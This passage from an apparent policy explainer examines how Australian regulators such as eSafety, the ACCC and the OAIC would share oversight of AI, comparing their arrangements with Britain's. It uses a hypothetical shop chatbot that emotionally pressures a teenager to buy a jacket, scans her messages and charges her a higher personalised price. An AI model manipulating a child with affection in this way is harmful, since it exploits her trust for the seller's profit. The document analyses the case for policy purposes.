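### Where the laws overlap

If Pip tells Zoe it will be "so sad" if she goes to the party without the jacket, the message could breach both the duty of care and the ban on unfair trading practices. The eSafety Commissioner and the ACCC could then investigate the same message, ask for the same records and seek separate penalties, so they would need to agree on who should go first.

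Privacy and online safety can also conflict. To notice that Zoe may have an eating disorder, the retailer has to scan her messages, but privacy law gives it reasons to collect less and delete more. The draft privacy bill has an exception for uses of data that another law authorises. The retailer might say that the duty of care authorises the scanning, but the duty only requires what is reasonably practicable, and lawyers could dispute whether such a general duty authorises anything in particular. Joint advice from the two regulators would help a lot.

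The third and least obvious overlap is between privacy law and personalised pricing. Consumer law does not generally stop the retailer from charging Zoe A$20 more without telling her. But under the draft privacy bill, her best interests would be a primary consideration when the retailer used her data, and using a child's private messages to raise her price would be very hard to call fair. The OAIC might therefore restrict personalised prices for children before Andrew Leigh, the minister responsible for consumer protection, finishes examining them. If Zoe were 25 and the retailer used only her shopping history, it would be much less clear whether that use was unfair.

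The company that developed Pip's underlying model may have no direct duty to Zoe, even if the model keeps producing affectionate messages. The duties planned for frontier companies concern "major risks", which may not include an overly affectionate shop assistant.

Zoe's parents would also have to divide their complaint. They could raise the friendship with the new external complaints body, the messages with the OAIC and the price with their state's consumer agency.

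### The regulators' forum

The regulators in this example already meet through the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG). The ACCC, the OAIC, the eSafety Commissioner and the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, formed it in March 2022. In June 2026 they signed an agreement on sharing information and coordinating their work, according to the OAIC's *Regulators strengthen joint oversight of digital platforms*.

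Under the agreement, the ACCC could tell the eSafety Commissioner what it had learned about Pip, if the law allowed it. The two could also plan their investigations together. But each regulator keeps its own powers and makes its own decisions. The forum cannot fine companies or order a member to take a case.

For 2026–28, DP-REG has committed its members to look together for possible reforms and to support "right-size regulation", leaving room for useful innovation while protecting the public. It measures its progress by whether it signs the agreement, holds training sessions and an event for community groups, and publishes a paper on resolving disputes. These measures would not show whether a family like Zoe's got help any faster.

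The paper could matter most to such a family. In May, the forum said it would look for disputes between platforms and consumers or small businesses that existing complaints schemes may not cover, according to MLex's *Australia's digital-platform forum to focus on dispute-resolution mechanisms* (2026). One place to complain, where staff passed each part of a complaint to the right regulator, would solve much of the parents' problem without a new AI act.

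DP-REG covers only some of the July priorities. Its members handle online safety, privacy and consumer law. Work safety regulators and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates automated decisions by federal agencies, are not members. The ACCC recommended in June 2025 that the government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum.

### One regulator or many?

The government justifies using many regulators by saying that they already know their subjects. The ACCC knows how shops mislead people about prices, and a work safety inspector knows what an exhausting shift looks like. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expects the AI Safety Institute to give these regulators independent advice on whether AI companies are obeying the law. Relying on existing regulators also avoids arguments about whether a product counts as AI. If a shop calculated Zoe's price with a simple formula, an AI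 regulator might have no power over it.

Charlton also rejects the idea that the government must choose between safety and investment. He told Middleton that the two were "fused", because people will not accept AI unless they trust it. That is a good reason for regulation, but it does not show that ten regulators would regulate AI better than one.

Kate Chaney, the independent MP, wants a stronger centre but has not insisted on a single regulator or AI act. Chaney's *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) proposed an expert body that would help existing regulators but have no regulatory powers itself. In one of her examples, the ACCC suspects that an AI shopping app is misleading people, and the institute tests how the app behaves in different situations. The institute could test Pip in the same way, by posing as customers of different ages and comparing the prices and flattery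 they get.

The institute the government announced in November 2025 is part of the industry department and has a small budget, whereas Chaney had wanted it to be independent and well funded, with no role in promoting AI. In *Seizing the reins on AI* (2026), Chaney also called for extending the ban on social media accounts for under-16s to companion apps that simulate emotional intimacy with children. In August, she welcomed the government's interest in some of her ideas but said that "the devil will be in the detail" (Kate Chaney, *Chaney dubious about 'devil in the AI detail'*, 2026).

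Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, went further and proposed an independent regulator called the Australian AI Safety Commission. The Senate's AI committee wanted a single law on high-risk AI in 2024. A single regulator could take one complaint from Zoe's parents and demand one set of records from the retailer. But it would need experts on child safety, privacy and prices, most of whom now work for the existing regulators. It also could not stop the retailer from quietly charging Zoe more unless Parliament first made the practice illegal.

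Johanna Weaver of the Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank, wants reforms to work together but does not say who should enforce them. She told a parliamentary inquiry that real change would take a duty of care, privacy reform and competition reform, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. Zoe's case supports her view, because each law covers something the others miss.

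### What businesses say about overlapping duties

Technology companies complained before Albanese's July speech that the government's AI policy lacked coherence, and law firms have since told their business clients much the same. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues at Clayton Utz, 2026) describes a "crowded field" of AI inquiries, standards and expectations, and Squire Patton Boggs calls the duty of care "another layer" of regulation. Law firms earn money by guiding companies through complicated rules, so they have some reason to stress the complications. But the work is real, since Pip's owner would need a written risk assessment for the eSafety Commissioner, a separate judgement about whether its use of data was fair, and a review of its sales methods.

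Businesses and Fraser agree that the policy is incoherent, but many businesses want fewer duties, while Fraser wants stronger ones. Both could benefit if the regulators used the same definitions and accepted one assessment of a chatbot for several purposes. That would save the retailer some paperwork and make it harder to give the OAIC and the eSafety Commissioner conflicting accounts. Fraser suggested that the duty of care could be the basis for a more coherent policy, since it is general enough to cover many kinds of harm.

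### Where the AI safety regulator would fit

The AI safety regulator announced in November would work alongside the existing regulators. It would enforce standards for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). If one of those companies developed the model that Pip uses, the new regulator could examine the company's safety framework while the eSafety Commissioner examined the retailer's app.

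The division is less clear when the same company develops a model and runs the service that uses it. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, so it might have to give the AI safety regulator a safety framework and the eSafety Commissioner a risk assessment for the same product. If ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to harm himself, both regulators might have reason to investigate.

The government has said more about the new regulator's links with security agencies than with consumer regulators. Defence minister Richard Marles said the plan should improve cooperation between bodies such as the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Office of Cyber Security, White reports. The focus on security makes sense after a break-in at a government website. It was still unclear on 5 December whether the regulator would join DP-REG. If it doesn't, the eSafety Commissioner might find the same fault in a dozen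 apps without knowing that they all use a model the AI safety regulator is already investigating.

### How Britain coordinates its regulators

Britain also divides responsibility for AI among existing regulators. The four that cover competition, privacy, communications and finance now meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which began in 2020. The forum is voluntary, like DP-REG, and has become important because Britain is "still in testing mode" on AI regulation, according to Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026).

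The British forum has its own chief executive and has set up an advice service that several regulators run together (Jones, 2025, *DRCF keynote speech*). A company like Pip's could ask such a service whether to scan messages for signs of an eating disorder, and get one answer instead of two. Australia could set up a similar service at little cost.

Britain has also moved some AI work closer to the prime minister. In August 2026 it appointed Ollie Ilott to lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

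British politicians are also debating whether to have a single AI regulator. Computer Weekly reports that a parliamentary committee was strongly interested in the idea. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to medicines, saying no developed country would leave them without a specific regulator. The regulators told the committee they preferred a stronger coordinating body because AI has so many uses.

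The comparison with medicines works better for frontier models than for shopping apps. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a specialist can test each one, as a medicines regulator tests a drug. A chatbot that sells jackets raises questions about prices, privacy and children that have little to do with how the model works. Australia's November plan roughly follows this division. It gives the developers of frontier models a new regulator and leaves most uses of the models to existing regulators. In London, Zoe's parents would also have to deal with three regulators, and the forum's advice service wouldn't help them much because it was designed for businesses.
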